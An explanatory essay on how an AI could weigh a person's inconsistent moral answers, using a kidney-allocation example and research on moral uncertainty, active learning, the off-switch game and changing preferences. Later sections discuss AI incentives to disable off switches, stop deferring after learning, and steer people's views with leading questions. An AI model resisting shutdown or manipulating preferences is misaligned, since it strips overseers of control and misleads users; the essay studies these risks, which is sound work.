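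The researchers then compared Borda voting, majority voting and "My Favorite Theory" by how many principles each respected or violated. The results varied so much between dilemmas that they were reluctant to rank the methods. With only two options, Borda voting is close to majority voting, except that a delegate can give both options zero when a principle doesn't favour either.

The moral parliament method assigns people credences that their answers don't justify. Someone who always saves the larger group will often save more law-abiding pedestrians too, by coincidence. The method would then give that person delegates for favoring the law-abiding, a principle they may never have considered.

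### Comparing stakes across views

Expected choiceworthiness favours B over A only because B's advantage on one view is much bigger than A's advantage on the other. The person's answers don't show how much bigger it is, and the two views may not even have a common unit of choiceworthiness.

One approach is to look for an outcome that is equally good or bad on both views. Wasting the kidney would presumably be very bad on both. A researcher could ask the person how large a risk of wasting the kidney they would accept to get it to the better patient, assuming first that one view is right and then the other. If the answers were 2% on the waiting-time view and 10% on the years-of-life view, and waste were equally bad on both views compared with the best outcome, the stakes would be five times as high on the years-of-life view.

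MacAskill and colleagues use a similar method for Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They use an estimate that saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200. They think it would clearly be wrong to let a child drown to keep that sum, and still wrong if the child had only a one-in-ten chance of drowning. At one in a hundred, they are much less sure. This suggests that the reason to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as strong as the reason to keep the money if he is wrong, but perhaps not a hundred times as strong.

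The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such shared ground may not exist between very different views, such as utilitarian and Kantian ones. Some philosophers therefore use a statistical rule to put the views on a common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every view. With only A and B available, the 5 shrinks to 1, and A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If C is also available, C wins with 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.77. A good compromise can therefore still be the best choice even if nobody can compare the stakes.

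Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord later proposed equalising the variance of each view's values over all possible options, instead of the gap between the options in one choice. A decision could then be unusually important on one view and trivial on another. But the variance depends on how much weight each possible option gets, and there may be no principled way to set those weights.

Takeshita and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they built a system meant to maximise expected choiceworthiness. They trained three language models on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics, and gave the three equal credence. Because a representative set of options is hard to choose, they divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over the options under consideration. When there are only two options, this makes the gap between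 them the same size for every model. So in a choice between two patients, the system would pick the one that most of the models scored higher, no matter how large the original differences in score were.

### Small credences in extreme views

If stakes do count, a view with very little credence can determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other has an even chance of containing four people or nobody. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which assigns −1 to entering the room that may hold four people and −2 to entering the other. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological view, which assigns −10,000 and −1,000 respectively. The expected values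 are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes to the single person because of a view it gives only 1% credence.

The same thing can happen with the kidney if 0.01 of the person's credence moves from the waiting-time view to a third view, on which it is a grave wrong to pass over patients because they have fewer years left. Before counting the third view, B now leads A by 1.5 − 0.69, or 0.81. If choosing B is more than 81 units worse than choosing A on the third view, that 1% of credence is enough to make A win.

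An AI that treats answer frequencies as credences can let rare mistakes decide high-stakes choices. In an easy choice between two kidney patients, about 1% of answers went against people's usual choice, probably mostly because of slips. If an AI treated that 1% as a credence of 0.01, it would choose the patient people almost always rejected whenever the stakes on that side were more than 99 times as large. Even rarer mistakes could change its decision at higher stakes, so a developer who wants a system to hedge should remove the slips first.

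Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, and they propose two replacements. One ranks options by their median value, weighted by the person's credence in each moral view. This rule isn't fanatical at all, but it selects A in the kidney example because the waiting-time view has more than half the credence. The minority view therefore has no effect on the choice, whether it has 30% of the credence or 1%.

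The other replacement is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. If the AI drops a tenth of the credence from both the top and bottom of each patient's values, the 1% view disappears and B still beats A. If it drops much more than a fifth from each end, A wins. The method doesn't specify how much to trim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to ignoring small probabilities, and adds that many small risks can add up to a large one.

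### Estimating an AI's moral uncertainty from people's choices

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, tried to learn both the moral views and their credences from data. They used a latent class model, which sorts people into a few groups with different priorities without knowing in advance who belongs to which. The value of an action *a* is then

V(*a*) = sum over classes of (share of people in the class × value of *a* to that class).

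This has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, with the population share in place of the credence.

The data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each judged 16 transport policies. The policies raised or lowered car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. Martinho and colleagues used a model that divided people into three classes. About 14% cared only about tax, 22% cared most about travel time, and 65% wanted improvements on all four, especially injuries. Models with four or more classes scored better on the statistical criterion, but the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret.

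The researchers compared an AI that used the three classes with one that fitted a single set of priorities to everybody. The two AIs ranked the 16 original policies identically, but disagreed on 85 (1.7%) of 5,000 random pairs of new policies. The researchers take these disagreements as a sign that moral uncertainty matters.

The model treats disagreement between people as uncertainty in the AI. The AI would have been "uncertain" even if all 99 commuters had been completely certain of their views. The model treats inconsistency within one person, which might reflect real doubt, as random error. Applied to kidneys, the method would treat each individual's inconsistency as noise and disagreement across the population as something like credence.

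Averaging utilities across classes also compares their stakes unintentionally. Utilities in a logit model are measured in units of noise, so a class that answers more consistently gets larger ones. Suppose 70% of people favour A with a utility gap of 0.85, and 30% favour B with a gap of 3 because they answer more consistently. Weighted by class size, the gaps are about 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so B wins even if the minority doesn't think more is at stake.

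The AI's uncertainty also has little effect on how it behaves. Each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same consequences, so the average over classes is also a weighted sum of those consequences. The morally uncertain AI therefore makes the same choices as an AI that is certain of one intermediate view, which may be why it rarely disagreed with the single-class version.

### Moral theories that compete for control

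Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, let moral theories vote on each action a simulated agent takes. They wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of the values it assigns. In their first method, Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes to use over an episode, and its votes are weighted by its credence. The method trains a voting strategy for each theory to achieve the best results by that theory's standards.

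They tested the agent on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which it can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. When there was only one decision, both theories cast all their votes on it, and the theory with the higher credence won, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the theories learned to save votes for when more was at stake. This is much like the bargaining in a moral parliament, which also depends on there being more than one decision.

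The agent also failed to compromise when it used Nash voting. In another version, it could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man onto the track. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism and doing nothing was the best under deontology, while diverting was acceptable under both. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley. It would almost certainly never choose patient C either.

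Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, uses each theory's real preferences and divides them by how much they typically vary. With this method, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly even. However, adding an option that every theory rates as very bad can change the result. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option of this kind, the agent often did nothing instead of diverting the trolley, because most of utilitarianism's influence now went toward avoiding doomsday, which left less for diverting the trolley.

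Variance voting within the single kidney decision has the same problem. With A, B and C available, it chooses C. A fourth patient, D, has waited one year and would lose thirty years of life because the operation would be fatal. D is worth −1 on the waiting-time view and −20 on the years-of-life view. Nobody would choose D, but adding D raises the standard deviation of the years-of-life view from about 2.2 to 10.1. This reduces that view's influence on the choice among the other patients, so variance voting chooses A instead.

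### Penalising uncertain rewards

A developer could also have the AI choose between the patients using the cautious reward score from Hahami and colleagues, −β log E[e^(−*r*/β)]. For B, the reward *r* is 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. With β = 1, B's score is −log(0.7 + 0.3e^(−5)), or about 0.35. A's score is −log(0.7e^(−1) + 0.3), or about 0.58, so the AI chooses A.

| β | A | B | C |
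|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Very large | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.73 |

The choice between A and B changes at a β of about 2. C scores highest at every β, because its worst value is 0.75 and the worst value of the others is 0. The popular shortcut of subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean works badly here, since with β = 1 it gives B a score of −1.1, although B's value is at least 0 under every view. Hahami and colleagues warn that the shortcut can be too pessimistic when β is small, but still recommend it as a default because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance.

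Pessimism makes sense as a guard against errors in the reward model, because training searches for the highest-scoring outputs, and these include many that the model has overrated. If the 5 is an unreliable estimate from the reward model, the AI should discount it. But if it comes from a moral view the person takes seriously, the discount penalises B because the person's views disagree about it. That disagreement is no reason to think that either view rates B too highly.

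The penalty also depends on where each view's scale has its zero. Many moral views specify how much better one option is than another without giving any option an absolute value. The same stakes could therefore be written as losses: choosing A loses 5 if the years-of-life view is right, and choosing B loses 1 if the waiting-time view is right. Expected choiceworthiness still favours B by 0.8. With β = 1, however, the cautious scores are now −3.81 for A and −0.79 for B, so changing only the zero points switches the AI's choice from A to B.

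A developer could handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately by applying the penalty within each view and then averaging across views. Suppose the reward model estimates B's value at 5 on the years-of-life view, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2. With β = 1, the penalty lowers the 5 to 3, and B's expected value becomes 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. That is still higher than A's 0.7 if there is no uncertainty about A's value. This method penalizes uncertainty in the reward model's estimates without reducing the minority view's 30% weight.

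### Counting the stakes twice

All of this assumes that the person's answers reveal a credence of 0.7, which they might not if the person had already considered the stakes. Suppose the person chooses by expected choiceworthiness with the random noise described earlier, on the same scale of half a unit. Someone who answers A 70% of the time must then judge A better by about 0.42 units. At stakes of 1 to 5, that requires a credence of about 0.90 in the waiting-time view.

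For this person, A's expected value is 0.90 and B's is 0.48, so A is the better choice. An AI that mistook the 0.7 for their credence and multiplied it by the stakes would choose B, hedging twice because the 0.7 already includes the person's own hedging. MacAskill and colleagues describe a related mistake in people who reject expected choiceworthiness because it would demand too much charity. If a moral view's demands are a reason to doubt it, they have already lowered the person's credence in that view, so they shouldn't count again as an objection to the rule.

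Following the person's usual answer is safer here, and it gives the same result as the noise reading even though the person's doubt is real. But that answer applies only to the stakes the person had in mind. If B were 10 units better on the years-of-life view instead of 5, its expected value would be 0.96, narrowly beating A's. The usual answer also leaves out C, which is still better than A or B at the original stakes, with an expected value of 1.06, because the person hedged only between the options they were offered.

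A developer could look for double hedging by varying the stakes. Someone who weighs the stakes should choose B more often as B's advantage grows, but someone who samples one moral view per answer should not.

An annotator may also hedge, picking the more balanced of two replies to a moral question because they are unsure. If the AI then mixes that reply with the alternative to allow for the annotator's doubt, the result could be vaguer than the annotator wanted.

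### Whose credence the AI should use

An AI that represents someone has good reason to use that person's credences, just as it would use their preferences. It is less clear whether it should also use their attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two views on choosing for someone else. Lara Buchak argues that people should adopt the other person's attitude to risk when they know it, while Luc Bovens thinks they may reasonably be more cautious. If developers tie the β in a cautious reward score to the penalty they use in training, they follow neither view.

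If the AI is supposed to do what is right, the person's credence is only evidence. Suppose people who are 70% sure of a moral answer were right only 55% of the time. An AI with no other information should then have a credence of 0.55 in the waiting-time view, and B would lead by more, 2.25 to 0.55. Unlike weather forecasts, moral answers have no agreed record against which to check such a figure, so the AI would have to estimate the person's reliability some other way.

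MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether someone should act on the credences they have or on those they ought to have. An AI may have to choose between these, because a person's answers can shift for bad reasons. If the questions about queue-jumping imagined earlier moved the person from 70% to 90% A, an AI that copied the new figure would give the kidney to A instead of B.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, which can give very different numbers. If 70% of the public are certain of A and 30% are certain of B, choosing B because more is at stake on that view lets a minority overrule a majority. There may be a good case for that, but it has to address fairness between people, which is not an issue when hedging for one torn person.

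### Giving each reading a probability

An AI doesn't have to commit itself to one reading of the person's answers. Let *n* be the probability that the noise reading is right and the person is simply convinced of the waiting-time view. Otherwise the person's credence in that view is 0.7. The average credence is then 0.7 + 0.3*n*, and the expected values are:

- A: 0.7 + 0.3*n*
- B: 1.5 − 1.5*n*
- C: 1.725 − 0.975*n*

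| Probability of the noise reading | A | B | C | Best of A and B | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.73 | B | C |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 1.48 | B | C |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.24 | A | C |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.99 | A | C |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.85 | A | A |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 | A | A |

If only A and B are available, the AI should choose A over B once it thinks the noise reading is more than about 44% likely. If C is also available, the AI should choose C until that probability reaches about 80%. The debate between the two readings therefore matters most when the AI has to choose between the two extremes, A and B.

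The AI can include the possibility of double hedging in the same way. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to noise, 0.4 to sampling and 0.3 to a person who has already weighed the stakes and has a credence of 0.90. The average credence in the waiting-time view is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.85. This is just above five sixths, the threshold above which A is better than B, but C is still the best of the three.

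Both these probabilities and the choice of rule are guesses. An AI that is unsure how to interpret the person may be equally unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, trim the extremes or follow the most likely view. Choosing among these rules would require a further rule, which could be just as uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole approach, while Trammell has shown that under fairly strong assumptions the competing rules eventually rank the same option as best.

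The AI must also estimate the 70% from a limited number of answers. If it starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, its best estimate is 8/12, or 0.67, after seven A answers and three B answers, and 0.70 after 700 and 300. On the credence reading, the ranking is the same with either estimate, with C first, B second and A third. The rule uses only the average of the AI's estimate of the person's credence, so its uncertainty about that credence matters only if it can learn more before acting.

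## When the AI should ask again or leave the decision to the person

An AI that has time before it acts can repeat the question, ask for the person's reasons, or let the person decide. Repeating the question works well if the person has a settled preference despite their varying answers. If they are in real doubt, the AI mostly learns how uncertain they are.

### What another answer is worth

Suppose the AI starts by treating every frequency of A answers as equally likely. After *a* A answers and *b* B answers, its beliefs about the frequency follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for unknown proportions) with parameters *a* + 1 and *b* + 1. Seven A answers and three B answers give Beta(8, 4), and seventy A answers and thirty B answers give Beta(71, 31).

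On the noise reading, if the noise is symmetric, the AI's probability that the person prefers A is the area under the beta curve to the right of 0.5. On the credence reading, if the person answers by sampling from their credences, the frequency with which they choose A is their credence in A.

The table assumes that only A and B are available and uses the earlier stakes of 1 unit for A on the waiting-time view and 5 units for B on the years-of-life view. Each value is how much better the AI could expect to do by learning something before it chooses.

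| | After 7 A and 3 B | After 70 A and 30 B |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of A | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Range with 95% probability | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| Noise reading: probability that the person prefers A | 0.89 | over 0.999 |
| Noise reading: value of unlimited repetition | 0.57 | under 0.001 |
| Credence reading: value of unlimited repetition | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| Credence reading: value of settling the doubt | 0.67 | 0.70 |

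On the noise reading, an AI with ten answers should choose A, but there is an 11% chance that the person really prefers B, in which case the choice loses 5 units. Asking the question enough times would remove that risk. On the credence reading, the AI should choose B. It would switch to A only if the credence is above five sixths, which has about a 10% chance of being true, and switching would usually gain little.

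On the noise reading, a single extra answer is worth about 0.05 units, because another B would change the AI's choice from A to B. On the credence reading, it is worth nothing, because the AI would choose B whatever the person said, and it would take thirteen A answers in a row to change its choice.

Once further answers are unlikely to change the choice, asking the person for reasons is worth more than repeating the question. If a conversation about those reasons had only a one-in-twenty chance of correctly settling the person's doubt, it would be worth about 0.03 units, more than the value of unlimited repetition on the credence reading. Adding the compromise patient C lowers the value of settling the doubt from 0.67 to 0.50, because C is a good option under both views.

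These figures slightly overstate the value of repetition because they ignore people's memory of their earlier answers. They may also overstate the value of conversation, since people can talk themselves into the wrong answer and sometimes invent reasons for choices they never made. But reasons can reveal things that many more choices would not, such as a false assumption about the dependant's age, or whether the person cares about different principles on different days.

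### Active learning for moral preferences

An AI can also ask about different patients instead of repeating one pair. In active learning, the AI uses the answers so far to pick the next question. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this to clinicians' judgments about symptoms, side effects and quality of life. Its method picks the comparisons that should reveal most about which treatment is better, rather than trying to learn all of the clinicians' preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that works out which features its human teacher left unclear and then asks about them.

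Most methods for choosing which pairs of responses to show a person assume that the person has one set of preferences. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a method that chooses pairs partly by the reward model's uncertainty about which response the person will pick. If a person picks one response 70% of the time, that uncertainty goes away once the model has estimated the 70% well. The method then moves on to other pairs, which saves effort, but it has no step for asking why the person was divided.

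In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences break these assumptions. Most of them scored each option by adding up its features with random weights. Each person answered 5 to 50 comparisons, and the researchers then tested how well a model fitted to those answers predicted 1,000 new choices. They compared choosing questions at random with two active methods. One picked the pair closest to a tie under the current model, and the other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer should add the most information to the model.

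In the first test, the simulated people's preferences changed partway through. Some narrowed their attention to one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to a new set of weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to learn about preferences the person no longer had.

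When the researchers added a random disturbance to each comparison, as in Ana's case, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. The near-tie method lost its advantage as noise grew, probably because noisy answers are least reliable when the options are nearly tied. When the researchers instead varied the weights from one comparison to the next, which is closer to Ben's case, neither active method beat random questions at almost any noise level.

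So if a person's answers flip because their standpoint changes, an AI may gain very little from choosing its questions cleverly. The simulation only loosely matches Ben's case, though, because the simulated weights varied around one central set instead of jumping between two opposed views. The active methods also lost much of their advantage when the fitted model had the wrong form, for instance when the simulated person used features that were missing from the model.

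No real person answered any of these questions, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also tested several methods on crowd-sourced human comparisons of simulated movements. None of the methods did better when it chose comparisons actively than when it chose them at random, and none of the models predicted the labels well. The labels came from many people, so these results may be due to disagreement between people, inconsistency within each person, or both.

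### The off-switch game

The AI could propose an action and let the person stop it, rather than ask more questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* when an AI that wants what the person wants would gain by doing this. In their model, the AI can act at once, which is worth *U* to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows *U*, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

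A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(*U*, 0), while deciding alone is worth the larger of 0 and the average of *U*. Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth strictly more whenever the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the person blocks the bad cases and keeps the good ones.

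In the kidney case, let *U* be B's advantage over A, where A is the patient who gets the kidney if the person stops the AI. Suppose the person is certain of one of the two moral views, and the AI assigns probability 0.7 to the waiting-time view. Then *U* is −1 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3. Choosing B at once has an average value of 0.8. Letting the person decide has an average value of 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, which is 0.7 higher.

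The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability *e* whichever view they hold, waiting is worth 1.5(1 − *e*) − 0.7*e*, or 1.5 − 2.2*e*.

| Chance of a mistake | Value of letting the person decide | Gain over choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. Waiting is worth the average of *U*π(*U*), and a standard identity for normal distributions turns this into

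μE[π] + σ²E[π′],

where E is the average over the AI's beliefs and π′ is how quickly approval rises as the action gets better. If μ is positive, the AI's alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting that gives

gain from waiting = σ²E[π′] − μ × P(the person stops the AI).

The first term is what the AI gains because the person's decisions depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would lose if the off switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. When μ is negative, the same formula holds with the absolute value of μ and the probability that the person overrules the AI's inclination to do nothing. If the AI is certain of *U*, the variance is zero, so it gains nothing from waiting and loses something whenever the person might err. The paper's example is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking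 to preschool.

In the formula, the gain from waiting also depends on whether people err less often when more is at stake. In the table, they err equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume noisy rationality, in which people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. If a person errs 30% of the time when 1 unit is at stake, then under logistic noise they err only about 1.4% of the time when 5 units are at stake. The gain from waiting is then about 0.47 instead of 0.04.

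*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines the off-switch game with learning from noisy choices. In its simulation, 1,000 people each gave an AI 30 noisy preferences. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred to them, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper also shows that when asking carries a penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

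### When the person is in doubt too

An AI that treats a person's changes of answer as noise has less reason to leave the decision to them, because each change then counts as evidence that they make mistakes. If it interpreted the seven-to-three split as a 30% error rate regardless of the stakes, it would gain almost nothing by letting the person choose.

A person whose answers flip because of moral doubt doesn't know *U*, although the off-switch game assumes they do. Suppose they have a credence of 0.7 in the waiting-time view and answer by sampling a view in proportion to their credences. They will choose B 30% of the time, whether or not B is the right choice. By their own credences, letting them decide therefore has an expected value of only 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, compared with 0.8 if the AI chooses B for them. If they instead weigh the stakes carefully, they will choose B themselves, and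 the AI neither gains nor loses by letting them decide.

Deferring to a torn person helps only if they can do something the AI can't, such as think the case through, consult a colleague or notice a consideration that the two moral views leave out. If that settled the matter correctly, the gain would again be 0.7. The AI can't tell from a flip rate whether the person can do this.

The AI and the person may also know different facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, an AI might know from a new test that patient B's body would reject the kidney. The obvious remedy in that case is to tell the person.

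A person may instead have no ranking of the patients. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who can't tell two options apart as accepting both, so deferring to that person has more than one possible value. Whether the AI should defer then depends on whether it judges deferring by the lowest of those values or the highest.

Some reasons to defer don't depend on who is more likely to be right. A hospital may want a doctor to decide because the doctor is answerable to the patients and their families. The off-switch game leaves out such reasons, and they don't get weaker when the doctor is torn.

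### Whether deference fades as the AI learns

If an AI defers only because it is uncertain about what the person wants, it will defer less as it learns. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders from a noisily rational person and infers the person's preferences from them. If its model of the person is right, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it eventually obeys only the orders that are best for the person.

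Treating inconsistent answers as noise could lead to a serious mistake in the kidney case. After seventy A answers and thirty B answers, the AI would be almost certain that the person prefers A. If the person then said B about a real patient, the AI would treat that answer as one more error and remain almost certain. The person might have slipped, but they might also have changed their mind for a good reason.

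Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. MIRI objects that an AI that cares about people's true preferences would do best to learn all it can by observing people, after which it would have no more reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

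An AI can safely stop deferring once it has learned what people want, but it can learn this only if its starting assumptions allow for the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in the set of reward functions an AI considers can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. If people have moral doubts, an AI that models their answers only as settled preferences plus noise has an error of this kind, and no number of answers will correct it.

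Similarly, in simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well. They suggest giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few. They also suggest having the robot obey at first while it checks whether its model can explain the person's first orders, and keep obeying if the model can't.

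Developers can't solve the problem just by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the AI's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. If the AI concludes that no evidence could reduce its uncertainty, it has nothing to learn from the person and will act on the average of the possibilities.

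Developers could also make deference a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an AI maximising a single stream of reward can't satisfy all five criteria in a well-known set for accepting correction in every setting the paper considers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Paul Christiano's proposal to train AI systems by directly rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Training for deference seems more promising for moral questions, since an AI trained this way could leave a decision to someone even after learning exactly how torn they were.

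### Reversible actions, conflicting answers and refusals

An AI can often act in a way that keeps the other option open. If it knows that someone is torn about reporting a colleague, it should prefer saving a draft, which the person can still send tomorrow. A transplant can't be undone, so the AI should ask its questions beforehand. Waiting can also do harm, since a donated kidney doesn't keep for long. On the figures above, a delay that loses more than 0.67 units isn't worth it even if the conversation is certain to settle the doubt.

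When there is time, the AI could show the person that they chose A seven times and B three times, along with any reasons they gave, and ask which answer they now endorse. In the reconsideration experiment described earlier, people removed more of their inconsistencies when they saw the related cases together. The AI should present both answers neutrally, without calling the B answers mistakes, because someone told they were wrong three times may agree just to seem consistent.

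The person should also be able to say that they endorse neither answer, perhaps because they would rather compromise, draw lots or let someone else decide. The AI can respect their refusal to choose without taking it as a measure of doubt.

Asking the person every time would exhaust them. It makes sense for the AI to ask when the stakes are high and the person's answer could change what it does, and to follow their usual answer when little depends on it.

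### After a real change of mind

Suppose the person chose A in the first seven sessions and B in the last three, and explains that a friend's transplant convinced them that years of life matter more. Treating the ten answers as a 70% credence in A would be a mistake, since the person may be quite sure of B. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or giving recent ones more weight. That is sensible when people are still working out their views, but it assumes that the later view should take priority.

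Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example where it is unclear which request the AI should follow. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. The second request is more recent, but the first was meant for exactly this situation.

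The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count when a person changes. The simplest rules go wrong in different ways:

- Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can reward the AI for changing them. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once converted he rates each further dose at 100, so converting him pays off within three steps.
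- Judging everything by the person's final preferences ignores all earlier objections, which gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate.
- Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can trap them in a view they would have outgrown. It can even lead the AI to change them. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life, and an AI loyal to his first ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

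Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the AI may do only what every version of the person would find at least as good as the AI doing nothing. They concede that this often leaves doing nothing as the only option. In the kidney case, the result depends on what happens if the AI does nothing. If the kidney would go to waste, both the earlier and the later self would rather give it to A, B or the compromise patient C, so the rule allows all three. If the kidney would go to A under the usual policy, the earlier self objects to B and C, so under the rule it always goes to A.

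No formula seems likely to settle this, but the person can often help. If they remember their old view, can explain what changed, and still prefer B after seeing their earlier answers, the AI has good reason to follow the later view. It has less reason to if the change followed a bad night's sleep or a persuasive advertisement, or if the person had asked in advance to be held to the earlier view. Gradual drift is harder to handle because people may not notice it. Keswani and colleagues saw signs of such drift in their larger kidney study, where the models of some people's choices changed from session to session.

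### Questions that change the answer

An AI that keeps asking about a moral question may change the view it is trying to measure. Suppose developers reward an AI for correctly predicting a person's next answer. If the person chooses A 70% of the time, the AI can predict A and be right 70% of the time. If it first asks a few questions about jumping queues that make the person choose A 90% of the time, the same prediction will be right 90% of the time. Training would then reward the AI for asking leading questions, even though nobody intended it to persuade people.

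Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop when they use the AI with how they would have developed without it. A developer could apply this to questioning by asking some people only the final question and others the whole series. If the two groups' final answers differ, the earlier questions have had an effect. This comparison can show an effect on groups, but not what a particular person would have said without the earlier questions.

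Making the AI look only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Such an AI has no incentive to start a long persuasion campaign. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately, and that looking further ahead can sometimes reveal its drawbacks. A leading question just before the final answer would also be rewarded almost immediately.

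Some influence from the AI is welcome. If it asks whether the person has considered B's extra years and they realise that they hadn't, their view has probably improved. But asking the same question repeatedly, or always without also asking about A's longer wait, would push them towards B. Developers could randomise which consideration comes first, keep the person's original answers on record, and avoid rewarding the AI for making people more consistent. A person who still says A seven times in ten with these precautions in place may not know which patient should get the kidney, and the AI shouldn't keep asking until they do.
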